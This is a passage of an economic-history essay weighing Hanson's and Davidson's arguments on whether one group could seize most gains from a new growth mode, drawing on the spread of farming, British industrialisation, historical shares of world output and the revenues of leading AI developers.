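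A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised another difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that trends are useless at moments like the origin of life, because nobody watching the universe beforehand could have predicted the first replicator. But Hanson already expects an enormous jump in growth, caused by software copies of human brains. If he is right about the cause, the next transition would be less surprising than the origin of life was, and it may be less likely to start somewhere everyone else has overlooked.

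### Where farming began

Hanson's own summary of the farming transition, in IEEE Spectrum, sounds rather like a takeover. A few of the world's 4 million people settled down to farm, and their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population. If we compare ways of life, this was a takeover, because farmers took nearly everything from foragers.

But these few people lived in several different regions. Archaeologists generally recognise at least half a dozen where people began to farm without learning it from elsewhere. The dates below are rounded, and specialists dispute many of them, partly because people often tended wild plants for thousands of years before the plants became recognisably domestic.

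| Region | Early crops and animals | Farming began (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils, goats | 11,500–10,500 |
| China | Rice, millet | 10,000–8,000 |
| Mexico | Squash, maize | 10,000–9,000 |
| Andes and northern South America | Squash, later potatoes | about 10,000 |
| New Guinea highlands | Taro, bananas | about 7,000 |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflowers | about 5,000 |
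| Africa south of the Sahara | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000–4,500 |

Farming's independent origins are good evidence that its gains were widely shared. Farmers in southwest Asia started some 6,000 years before those in eastern North America. At Hanson's farming-era doubling time of 909 years, that lead allowed for six to seven doublings, or about hundredfold growth, yet it did not prevent others from starting to farm on their own.

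The reason, though, is mostly geography. Oceans, deserts and unsuitable climates stopped the first farmers from reaching the other regions. Once ships could cross the Atlantic, the early lead, or whatever had grown out of it, mattered a great deal. After 1492, Europeans whose crops and livestock came largely from the southwest Asian centre conquered the descendants of the American farmers, and the diseases they brought killed most of the population. Geography will not protect a rival AI project, though secrecy or export controls might sometimes keep competitors apart.

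### Farmers who replaced foragers

For most of the twentieth century, archaeologists disagreed about how farming spread within each region. Farmers might have moved in and outnumbered the foragers (displacement), or foragers might have learned to farm from their neighbours (imitation). DNA can distinguish the two even when they leave very similar pots and seeds behind.

Europe is the best-studied case. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* describes how farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, began to enter Europe about 8,600 years ago. The first farmers of central Europe were genetically very different from the earlier hunter-gatherers, which moved most researchers towards the view that the farmers had displaced them. Farming reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, so the frontier advanced at roughly 1 km a year.

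The foragers left descendants among the farmers. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* puts the average ancestry of these farming populations at about 80% farmer and 20% hunter-gatherer, with the hunter-gatherer share rising over time as farmers absorbed the groups around them. That share is 10–15% in Europeans today, partly because herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived about 5,000 years ago and mixed with the population, reducing both shares.

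Farmers could end up with 20% forager ancestry even if far fewer than one in five of them had started out as foragers. The frontier took about 90 generations to cross Europe. If foragers supplied one in every 400 members of each new generation of frontier farmers, the farmers who reached the far side would have about 20% forager ancestry, because 0.9975⁹⁰ is about 0.8. Much of the mixing came later, after farmers had settled in a region, so the share of foragers joining at the frontier was probably even smaller.

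Foragers' genes could enter a farming population if foragers took up farming or had children with farmers. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, tried to separate these two routes using a mathematical model, simulations of individual farmers and foragers, and ancient DNA. They conclude that few foragers learned to farm and that people mostly had children within their own group.

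The spread of Bantu languages across Africa was longer and covered more varied country. Bantu speakers carried farming, and later ironworking, through the Congo rainforest and on to the savannas of the east and south. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) analysed DNA from 1,763 people in 14 countries, 1,526 of them Bantu speakers from 147 populations, and from 12 people who lived about 100 to 700 years ago. It dates the start of the expansion, in western Africa, to between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago.

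Fortes-Lima and colleagues found that genetic diversity falls steadily with distance from Cameroon, which suggests that the languages and crops spread mainly through migration. This is the expected pattern when a small group leaves to found a new settlement, a small group from there founds another, and so on, with each group taking only part of the variety it came from. If the languages and crops had spread mainly by imitation, each region's people would mostly descend from the foragers who lived there before. The pattern became clearer when the researchers removed the stretches of DNA that came from local people, using 49 populations that each had at least 70% west-central African ancestry.

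Local people still contributed a good deal of ancestry in some places. Bantu speakers in the Democratic Republic of Congo have ancestry from rainforest hunter-gatherers, and those in South Africa, Botswana and Namibia have ancestry from Khoe-San peoples. *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone* examines maternally inherited DNA from more than 900 Bantu speakers in southern Africa and attributes most of its variety to mixing with the earlier inhabitants. Many local women must therefore have joined Bantu-speaking communities. Bantu speakers reached southern Africa between 2,000 and 1,200 years ago. They had spread about 4,500 km from Cameroon, measured in a straight line, at an average of 1 to 2 km a year.

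All of these figures may understate displacement. *The genomic footprints of migration* warns that ancestry data can miss migrants who were genetically similar to the people they joined, or who left no children in their new home.

### Foragers who became farmers

Imitation was more important close to where farming began. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers of central Anatolia* (Feldman et al., 2019) compares the genome of a hunter-gatherer who lived in Anatolia about 15,000 years ago with those of early farmers from Anatolia and the Levant. It estimates that 80–90% of the Anatolian farmers' ancestry came from the local hunter-gatherers, so the local population took up farming rather than being replaced. They probably learned to farm from neighbours to the south and east, or developed farming alongside them.

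Similarly, the early farmers of what is now Iran differed genetically from those of the Aegean. So at least two quite different populations in southwest Asia took up farming, and each had descendants who farmed.

Being next to empty or thinly populated land mattered at least as much as being first to farm. The farmers who colonised Europe gained a continent, perhaps without having domesticated any of the crops they planted there. They descended mostly from Anatolian foragers, who may have copied farming from others.

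It also complicates Hanson's explanation for the shrinking advantage, which is that innovators displace fewer people when others can learn from them. European foragers belonged to the same species as the farmers, lived beside them for centuries and sometimes married them, so they were surely capable of learning to farm. Most seem not to have done so, which suggests that access to an innovation did not ensure that people adopted it in time. They may have disliked the work, lacked seed and animals, or lost the best land before they saw the need.

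### Holding the unit fixed

Part of Hanson's trend comes from changing the kind of group he compares. For the first humans he compares our species with chimpanzees, for farming he compares farming communities with foragers, and for industry he compares Western Europe with everyone else. We would expect a larger and better-defined group to win more completely, so it makes sense to compare the same kind of group each time.

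If we compare breeding populations, the two older transitions support Hanson. Neanderthals account for 1–3% of the ancestry of the people who replaced them, and European foragers for 10–20%. The foragers also had more time, measured by economic growth. World output grew by a few hundredths of a doubling while modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, and doubled about three times while farming spread across Europe. But this trend rests on two points, and Hanson's growth series doesn't count the first, the replacement of the Neanderthals, as a transition.

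There is no trend among organised groups, the unit most like an AI project, because no group controlled either transition. This is weak evidence about organisations that can send instructions around the world in a second, though at first it looks like the strongest evidence on Hanson's side. The people of Ranis bred within a group of a few hundred, and early farmers had no writing, horses or states, so neither could have run a continent, however large their advantage.

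| Transition | Who gained | Who lost | How long it took | Did one organised group control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life (Yudkowsky's first takeover) | All descendants of one replicator | Any rival replicators | Unknown | No |
| Modern humans in Europe | One species; most of the earliest bands died out | Neanderthals, with 1–3% of non-African ancestry surviving | At least 5,000 years | No |
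| Farming worldwide | Farmers from at least half a dozen separate regions | Most foragers | Over 6,000 years to begin in every region | No |
| Farming in Europe | Descendants of Anatolian farmers | European foragers, with about 20% of ancestry at first and 10–15% today | About 2,600 years to reach Britain | No |
| Bantu expansion | Many Bantu-speaking communities | Local foragers and herders, whose surviving share varies by region | Roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years to reach southern Africa | No |
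| Farming in central Anatolia | Local foragers who took up farming | No clear loser | Uncertain | No |

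## Who gained from industrialisation

Industrialisation left patents, court judgments, wills and trade statistics, so we can trace particular firms and countries as well as whole populations. It also offers a closer parallel to an AI project under one command than prehistory does. James Watt and Richard Arkwright each built a firm around an invention that helped start the new economy, and each held a legal monopoly on his invention for a time.

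### Watt, Arkwright and their competitors

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, introduced in 1712, wasted most of its fuel because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. In 1769 Watt patented a separate vessel for condensing the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot. Parliament extended his patent to 1800. Even with this monopoly, Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, usually charged only a third of what the customer saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine, leaving the customer the other two-thirds.

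By 1800 Boulton and Watt had supplied nearly 500 of the more than 2,000 steam engines installed in Britain during the eighteenth century. Many coal mines kept their Newcomen engines because their own coal was too cheap to be worth saving. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, rival engineers infringed Watt's patent and mine owners withheld their payments. Historians have commonly held that English courts routinely ignored patent rights until about 1830, as Bottomley (2016) notes in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*. The courts did uphold Watt's patent, but he got a decisive judgment only in 1799, a year before it expired.

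From 1811 Cornish engineers published monthly reports on how well their engines performed, and copied whatever worked. The engines' average fuel efficiency roughly tripled by the 1840s, although no single firm owned the improvements. That fits Hanson's view that useful tools improve through many small contributions. Most of steam's contribution to British growth came after 1830, through railways, steamships and factories, when Watt's 31-year monopoly had already ended.

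Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769. In 1775 he patented a set of machines for carding, which disentangles raw cotton so that it can be spun. He built mills and sold licences to other people. In 1782 he claimed that the business based on his machines employed more than 5,000 workers. But his spinning patent expired in 1783, and a court cancelled the carding patent in 1785 after witnesses testified that other people had invented parts of the machinery. A count in 1788 listed 143 mills of Arkwright's type in Britain, most of them owned by other people.

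By then a better machine was spreading, the spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton had finished in 1779 and never patented. When he surveyed the industry in 1811, he counted more than 4 million spindles on mules and about 300,000 on Arkwright's machines.

Arkwright left about £500,000 when he died in 1792, which made him one of the richest commoners in Britain. That was about a quarter of 1% of Britain's annual output around 1800. Inventors in general did well, though less so than Arkwright. *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution* (Bottomley, 2019) used probate records, which value the property people leave at death, to study 422 British inventors who died between 1800 and 1870. About 14% of them left £50,000 or more, compared with 0.16% of adult men.

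Rich families might have produced more inventors, so Bottomley also looked at the inventors' brothers. Of the 52 brothers he found for inventors in the £50,000 group, only six left as much. He concludes that invention paid. His list probably overstates how much it paid, because it favours inventors whose work was successful enough for historians to remember them. Even so, 29% of the inventors on the list left less than £200 or no will.

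So an inventor could get rich without coming close to controlling the new economy. One reason is that each invention improved only a few processes. McCloskey (2009) argues in *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* that productivity also rose in glass, chemicals, shoemaking, brass, toys and instruments, and that most of the new ideas came from workshops. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley disagree, and think progress was confined to a few industries for much longer. But even if they are right, no single firm was closer to a takeover, because cotton, the most dynamic of those industries, had hundreds of competing firms.

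Owners of land and capital did not, as a class, capture most of the gains. According to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), they typically received half or more of all income in farming societies, but normally receive less than a quarter in modern industrial economies. Clark considers unskilled workers the biggest winners. Horses did much worse. About a million worked in Britain in the early nineteenth century, but a hundred years later engines had made most horses' work worth less than the cost of their feed. Clark sees nothing in the record to guarantee that growth will keep benefiting unskilled people.

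### Britain's lead over other countries

The usual estimates of Britain's share of world output come from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The first column of figures below is his, and the other three follow from his totals for output and population. The "offshoots" are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Year | Britain's share of world output | Britain's share of Western Europe's output | Britain's output per head compared with the rest of Western Europe | Share of world output produced by Western Europe and its offshoots |
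|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 6% | 8% lower | 18% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 13% | 29% higher | 22% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 23% | 54% higher | 25% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 27% | 86% higher | 43% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 25% | 56% higher | 54% |

Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture. The figures include Ireland but leave out the rest of the empire, so they don't measure the output of all the territory Britain ruled.

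Britain's share of world output tripled between 1700 and 1870, but much of the early rise came from having more people. Between 1700 and 1820 the population grew about 2.5-fold, while output per head grew by 36%. Even in 1870, China, with more than ten times as many people, produced nearly twice as much as Britain, and India produced about a third more.

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose higher and fell faster. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactures in 1750, 4% in 1800, 10% in 1830, 20% in 1860, 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913. *World Capitalism*, a set of lecture slides, has a higher peak of 32% in 1870 but the same 14% just before the First World War. The earlier figures probably differ because Bairoch also counted handicrafts, which Asia still produced in large quantities. On either estimate, Britain never made more than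 about a third of the world's manufactures.

When Britain lost its lead depends on the measure. In 1870 Britain's output per head was second only to Australia's, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). *British Economic Growth and Development* describes how the United States matched Britain's total output within a few years of 1870 and had overtaken it in income per head by the beginning of the twentieth century.

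American factories had overtaken British ones much earlier. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* puts American industry's output per worker 50% above Britain's in 1870 and 100% above it by the eve of the First World War. Britain's share of world manufacturing therefore peaked when its factories were no longer the most productive. Size and experience seem to have kept it ahead for a while after others had better methods.

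Other countries got hold of the main machines fairly quickly, but took much longer to industrialise. The last column below gives the economist W. W. Rostow's dates for the start of sustained industrial growth. Historians dispute these dates, and many doubt that growth had such clear starting points.

| Country | First cotton mill with British-style machinery | First steam railway | Rostow's date for sustained growth |
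|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1771 | 1825 | 1783 |
| France | mid-1780s | early 1830s | 1830 |
| Belgium | about 1800 | 1835 | 1833 |
| United States | 1790 | 1830 | 1843 |
| Germany | 1784 | 1835 | 1850 |
| Japan | 1867 | 1872 | 1878 |

On Rostow's dates, France and Belgium began to industrialise about 50 years after Britain, the United States and Germany 60 to 70 years after, and Japan 95 years after. The machines reached most of these countries much sooner. Railways spread faster than cotton mills, reaching the United States and the Continent within about ten years of Britain. Even in Japan, which had kept out nearly all foreigners until the 1850s, the lag behind Britain was 47 years for railways, compared with 96 for cotton mills.

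McCloskey thinks it is a mistake to picture industrialisation as a race in which every country passes through the same fixed stages. Latecomers could skip stages by borrowing techniques, as Europe had once borrowed from Asia. Britain also borrowed technology from abroad once it had fallen behind.

France may also have been closer to Britain than its late start suggests. Hallmann, Rosenberger and Yavuz (2021) used French patents from 1791 to 1855 to compare each industry's rate of invention in the two countries. Industries with many British inventions tended to have many French ones too. That could mean ideas spread quickly between the countries, or that inventors in both saw the same opportunities. Either way, the acceleration looks more European than purely British.

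It is still unclear why Britain was ahead. One leading theory is that its inventors could access existing knowledge more easily. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2026) tests this theory by using patent data to estimate how hard it was to access knowledge in both countries. If the theory is right, Britain's advantage lay in a network of people who learned from one another, which a single firm could hardly have kept to itself.

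### The bans on emigration and machinery exports

Britain tried to keep its techniques at home. An Act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and emigrants who ignored an official warning to return within six months lost their property and nationality. In 1750 Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. It added cotton and linen machinery in 1774, and tools for working iron and steel in the 1780s.

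The laws failed mainly because people could carry the knowledge in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by a former partner of Arkwright's, sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had Arkwright-style machines running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. In 1799 William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, moved to Verviers, in what is now Belgium, and began building machines for its wool industry. His son John opened a large engineering works near Liège and is said to have boasted that new British inventions reached him within ten days. Others smuggled the machines themselves. Lieven Bauwens, a manufacturer from Ghent, got a spinning mule out of Britain in pieces, hidden in cargo.

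Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824, when perhaps 2,000 skilled British workers were already on the Continent. It then allowed some machinery exports under licence, and in 1843 it abolished the remaining restrictions. Britain's machine builders had wanted to sell abroad, while cotton manufacturers preferred to keep the machines from their foreign competitors. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world predicts the same conflict in an AI boom, in which American firms would compete to sell technology abroad even if their sales reduced America's share of future output.

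The export bans may have delayed competitors by some years, but it is hard to say how many. From 1793 to 1815 Britain was almost continuously at war with France, and the fighting and blockades probably did more than the bans to slow industry on the Continent.

Parliament was also trying to protect particular trades and had no plan to capture a new growth mode, which hardly anyone knew existed. McCloskey points out that the leading British economists, including Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill, missed the great rise in incomes as it began around them. Mill still expected little from technical progress in 1845, decades after Watt's patent had expired. A government that expects AI to transform the economy could try much harder to keep its lead than Britain did, so Britain's experience is weak evidence about how a determined effort would turn out.

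### Western Europe and the rest of the world

Access to the machines did not make every country rich. Clark says the new techniques were fairly easy to export to most of the world. By 1900 Alexandria, Bombay and Shanghai had low transport costs, access to capital markets and institutions that tied them closely to the British economy, but growth there remained halting. Clark argues that factories also depended on a social environment in which people worked together effectively, which was much harder to copy. Other historians put more weight on colonial rule, or on the lack of governments that could protect and promote new industries.

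Industrialisation led to the Great Divergence. On Maddison's figures, people in Western Europe and its offshoots produced about twice as much per head as everyone else in 1820, and 4.5 times as much by 1913. Over the same period, the share of world output produced by Asia without Japan fell from 56% to 22%. Some historians, including Bairoch and Kenneth Pomeranz, think the richer parts of Asia were much closer to Western Europe before industrialisation than Maddison estimates. If they are right, the gap opened later and more suddenly but ended up no smaller.

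Most of the region's gain came from land that Europeans had settled. Between 1700 and 1913, the combined share of world output produced by Western Europe and its offshoots rose by 32 percentage points. The offshoots account for 21 of those points, as their share grew from 0.2% to 21%. As with the first farmers in Europe, having thinly populated land to expand into mattered a great deal, and the newcomers again displaced many of the people who already lived there.

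European political control grew even faster than European output. By a standard estimate from the historian David Fieldhouse, Europeans held about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. Europeans had already won a large empire by 1800 through sailing ships, guns and disease, before industry had much effect.

The Battle of Omdurman, in September 1898, is a clear case of industry deciding a conquest. A British and Egyptian force of about 25,000 had come to Sudan to destroy the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled the country since 1885. The force had machine guns, modern artillery, gunboats on the Nile and a new railway across the desert to bring supplies. About 50,000 Mahdist soldiers attacked it, most of them with spears, swords or old rifles. Around 10,000 Mahdists died, compared with about 50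 British and Egyptian soldiers. Britain then controlled Sudan until the 1950s.

Two years earlier, in March 1896, the much larger army of neighbouring Ethiopia had routed an Italian invasion force at Adwa. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, some of them Italian. Ethiopia had almost no industry, but it could buy these weapons because the industrial countries competed with one another for customers and influence.

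Ethiopia was an exception, though, and competition among Europeans protected few others. A commenter on Forethought's essay makes this point with heavy irony. He writes that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials lay outside Europe, and many European states and companies were competing for them, so Africans, Asians and Americans should have captured most of the gains from trade. In fact, the Europeans often used force to set the terms. Having several rival AI projects would likewise not guarantee much for people without one of their own.

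A large economy did not guarantee safety either. China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 and forced China to open ports and give up Hong Kong. The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade* attributes China's tiny share of world trade in the late nineteenth century to its long preference for self-sufficiency and to British gunboat diplomacy.

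Nuclear weapons may have made conquest of this kind much harder to repeat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because each could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked the problem, but replied that a country with a big enough economic lead would eventually gain the technology to disarm its rivals. The colonial wars are not evidence either way, because none of the losers had a comparable deterrent.

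### Hanson's claim and Davidson's eightfold rise

Hanson claimed in *Outside View of Singularity* that Britain gained less on its neighbours than Western Europe gained on the rest of the world. Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution", and uses that factor to suggest how far the United States might rise with AI.

Davidson's footnote, which gives different dates from his main text, says Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. This closely matches Maddison's figures of 1.1% for 1500 and 8.2% for 1913. But the share had already reached 2.9% by 1700, long before Watt or Arkwright. It tripled between 1700 and its peak in 1870. It grew only about 2.3-fold from 1760, the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution, to that peak, assuming it rose steadily between 1700 and 1820. Davidson's eightfold rise therefore covers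 four centuries, most of them before industry took off.

Hanson's claim also depends on the dates chosen. Britain's share of world output is its share of Western Europe's output multiplied by Western Europe's share of world output, so any rise in Britain's share can be split into changes in those two shares.

| Period | Rise in Britain's share of world output | Rise in Britain's share of Western Europe | Rise in Western Europe's share of the world |
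|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1913 | 7.3-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1700–1913 | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1820–1913 | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |

Hanson is right about 1820 to 1913, when Britain gained only about 10% on its neighbours' share and most of its rise came from being part of a rising region. He is wrong if the period starts in 1700, at least about total output, because Britain's share of Western Europe's output then grew more than Western Europe's share of the world's. His claim fails badly over the four centuries Davidson uses. Hanson and Davidson can both be right, but only about different periods.

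Hanson's case is stronger if the region includes the offshoots. Britain's share of the region's output then rose only from 13% in 1700 to 15% in 1913, while the region's share of world output rose about 2.5-fold. But much of the offshoots' population descended from British and Irish settlers, so the offshoots' growth is partly a British gain if one counts descendants, as Hanson mostly does.

Hanson's best evidence is that neither Watt's firm nor Arkwright's controlled even its own industry for long. Britain's case is more mixed. It was the leading industrial country for most of the nineteenth century and nearly doubled its share of Western Europe's output from 1700 to 1913, but its neighbours adopted its methods and it never produced even a tenth of world output. People outside the region waited much longer to benefit. European empires ruled much of Africa and Asia until after the Second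 World War, and in 2001 Western Europe and its offshoots still produced about six times as much per head as the rest of the world.

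## The largest share of world output anyone has held

Britain alone never produced a tenth of world output, but it also ruled India, and other states have had far more people. Still, Hanson's companion premise, that no state or firm has produced most of world output, is correct as far as anyone can tell. Firms have fallen far short of half, but one or two states have come closer to it than the usual figures suggest.

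### The largest states

Maddison's 2001 table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* puts no country above 33% of world output in any year. India reached that share around the year 0, though it was then a collection of kingdoms, and China reached it in 1820.

| State | Date | Share of world output | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | AD 14 | 24% | 20–40%, with the top of the range around AD 150 |
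| Song China | about 1100 | 31% | 25–45% |
| Mughal India | 1700 | 24% | 20–30% |
| Qing China | 1820 | 33% | 25–40% |
| British Empire | 1870 | 23–24% | 20–27% |
| United States | 1950 | 27% | 27–35% for 1945–50; perhaps 40–50% at market exchange rates |

The ranges are rough judgements based on high and low estimates of population and income, not statistical margins. Maddison later estimated that the Roman Empire had 44 million people with an average income of about $570 in 1990 prices. Some historians put its population above 70 million in the second century. If the world then had only 190 million people, as the lowest estimates suggest, Rome's share would approach 40%.

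The British figure comes from Maddison's totals for Britain and Ireland, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which add up to 22.6% of world output. The remaining colonies add a percentage point or two. India accounts for more than half of the 22.6%, and the British government had little control over what Indian farmers grew or whom they sold it to.

Maddison's later editions hardly changed these shares. Britain's own share in 1870 is 9.1% in the 2001 table and 9.0% in the 2003 edition. But both editions rely on the same benchmark, a comparison of price levels between countries in 1990, which Maddison projected backwards using each country's estimated growth. An error in the benchmark therefore affects the estimates for all earlier years. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* compares three benchmarks and the biases each introduces.

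It is possible to check how wrong the estimates would have to be for a state to have passed half. If a state has a fraction p of the world's people, and its income per head is r times everyone else's, its share of world output is

share = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

A country produces half of world output when its income per head is (1 − p)/p times that of everyone else, where p is its share of the world's population. In 1950 the United States had 6% of the world's people, so it would have needed an income per head about 16 times that of everyone else. Its actual income per head was about 6 times as high. Qing China had 37% of the world's people in 1820 and would have needed only 1.7 times the income per head of everyone else, but its people were slightly poorer than average.

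Song China is the state most likely to have produced more than half of world output. Around 1100 it had perhaps 100 million people, a little under a third of humanity, so reaching half would have required an income per head about 2.2 times the average elsewhere. Maddison thought Chinese incomes were close to the world average at the time, but the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since estimated them at roughly twice Maddison's figure. If they are right, and Maddison was right about everyone else, Song China produced about 47% of world output. That is probably too high, because similar research has nearly doubled the estimate for England in the same period, and Maddison may have underestimated incomes in other regions too. A share above half would be surprising, but the evidence is too poor to rule it out.

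Guinness World Records makes an even larger claim for the Achaemenid Empire of Persia, crediting it with 44% of the world's population around 480 BC. That figure is based on nearly 50 million subjects. Other estimates of the empire's population run from 17 to 35 million, in a world of at least 100 million people.

### Purchasing power and market exchange rates

Maddison's shares use purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere, so a haircut in Shanghai counts for as much as a similar one in Chicago. Converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates instead makes poor countries' economies look smaller, because haircuts, rents and meals cost less there.

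The choice of measure changes which country is in front. The United States produces about 26% of world output at market exchange rates but about 15% at purchasing power parity, while China produces about 17% on the first measure and 19% on the second. The gap between the two measures of the US share was larger when other countries were poorer. In 1960, the United States produced about 40% of world output at market rates, according to World Bank data, compared with 24% on Maddison's figures. The Bank has no Soviet figures for that year, so its percentage may be too high.

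According to the historian Paul Kennedy, the United States accounted for more than half of the world's manufacturing and about a third of its goods of all types in 1945. The Common claim that it produced half of the world's output is less careful. At market exchange rates, the American share of total output may briefly have come close to half, but governments controlled most exchange rates then, and the German and Japanese currencies had almost no value abroad.

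Neither measure of output is clearly right for a contest over AI. Output at market exchange rates better indicates how many imported chips a country can afford, while output adjusted for purchasing power better indicates what it can do with its own workers, such as build power stations or equip an army.

### Measuring a firm against the world

World output is the total value added by all producers, so a firm's share of it is the firm's value added divided by that total. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, which equals the sum of its wages, profits, depreciation and a few smaller items. If a baker sells bread for $5 and paid a miller $2 for the flour, the baker has added $3. Using the baker's $5 in sales instead would count the flour twice, once for the miller and once for the baker.

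In the financial year to January 2025, Walmart had revenue of about $680 billion, or 0.6% of world output. But it paid about $510 billion for the goods it sold, so its value added was at most 0.15% of world output. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, probably holds the modern record for value added as a share of world output, because its oil costs so little to produce. In 2022, when oil prices were high, it earned about $300 billion before tax, so its value added was at least 0.3% of world output.

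Market value is even more misleading. It is an estimate of all the profits a firm will ever make, whereas world output covers a single year. The Dutch East India Company was valued at 78 million guilders. Dutch output in the early eighteenth century was perhaps 250–300 million guilders a year, and the Dutch Republic produced about 1% of world output, so the company was worth about 0.3% of one year's world output. Popular rankings convert the same valuation to nearly $8 trillion in modern money, which would be about 7% of the world's annual output today. The company's yearly sales, about 20 million guilders, were less than 0.1% of world output, and its value added was lower still because it had bought most of its spices and textiles in Asia.

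The English East India Company handled only a minority of Britain's trade, and the claim that it once handled half of the world's is another exaggeration. Maddison estimates that world exports were only about 1% of world output in 1820, so even half of all trade would have been about 0.5% of output.

But the English company also governed, and by 1820 it ruled or supervised most of India, which produced 16% of world output. No other firm has had political control over so much production, although the company mainly taxed the Indian farmers and weavers who did the work.

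Standard Oil, a commercial near-monopoly, refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. In 1906 it made a profit of about $80 million. If its wages and other internal costs came to another $80 million, its value added was about $160 million, or roughly 0.5% of American output and 0.1% of world output.

### The leading AI developers

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The shares below divide the annualized revenue of the two leading specialist AI companies by that total. They are slightly too high because world output has grown since.

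| Company and period | Yearly rate | Share of world output | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $44 billion | 0.04% | Company filing |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $68 billion | 0.06% | Company report |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $40 billion | 0.03% | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | $50 billion | 0.04% | Unnamed sources |

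Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in a filing with the American securities regulator, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its quarterly figure of $10 billion comes from one anonymous Bloomberg source, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies have also counted revenue differently, so the table does not reliably show which is ahead.

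Unnamed sources have already caused one large error. In late September the press put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had taken a figure of $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and added that growth to it. The correct figure was about $50 billion. The error hardly matters when the threshold is half of world output.

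The shares are smaller when measured by value added. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). Its value added was therefore at most $7.4 billion, or 0.013% of world output at a yearly rate. But only $2.4 billion of the computing served paying customers. If statisticians counted the rest as investment in new models, as they usually do with research, value added would be closer to revenue.

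OpenAI's value added may even be negative. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites a press report of a $10.9 billion operating loss for the quarter. Unless OpenAI's wages and depreciation exceeded that loss, it used up goods and services from other firms worth more than its own sales.

Investors value these companies at far more than their annual revenue. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is 1.7% of a year's world output, or about 30 times the company's share by revenue. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. That fall erased roughly $250 billion of market value in a day, several times Anthropic's annual sales. A few weeks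 earlier, the research firm New Constructs had valued the whole company at $150 billion.

Google's AI work is harder to measure against world output because Google does not report it separately. Its parent company, Alphabet, had total revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. That total was a third of 1% of world output.

No AI developer's share of world output is anywhere near the shares that large states have held, or even Aramco's. This is only modestly reassuring, because shares can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, and it would now need about ten more doublings to reach half of today's world output. It more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, which is still far too fast to last in an economy that grows by about 3% a year.

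### Why nobody passed half

Population was the main limit on a farming state's share of world output. When people live near subsistence, producing half of the world's output takes nearly half of its people, and enough land to feed them. Industry weakened the link between population and output, but even the United States in 1950 was limited by having only 6% of the world's people. Population would matter much less to an AI project that could make its own workers by copying software, because it would not depend on human labour.

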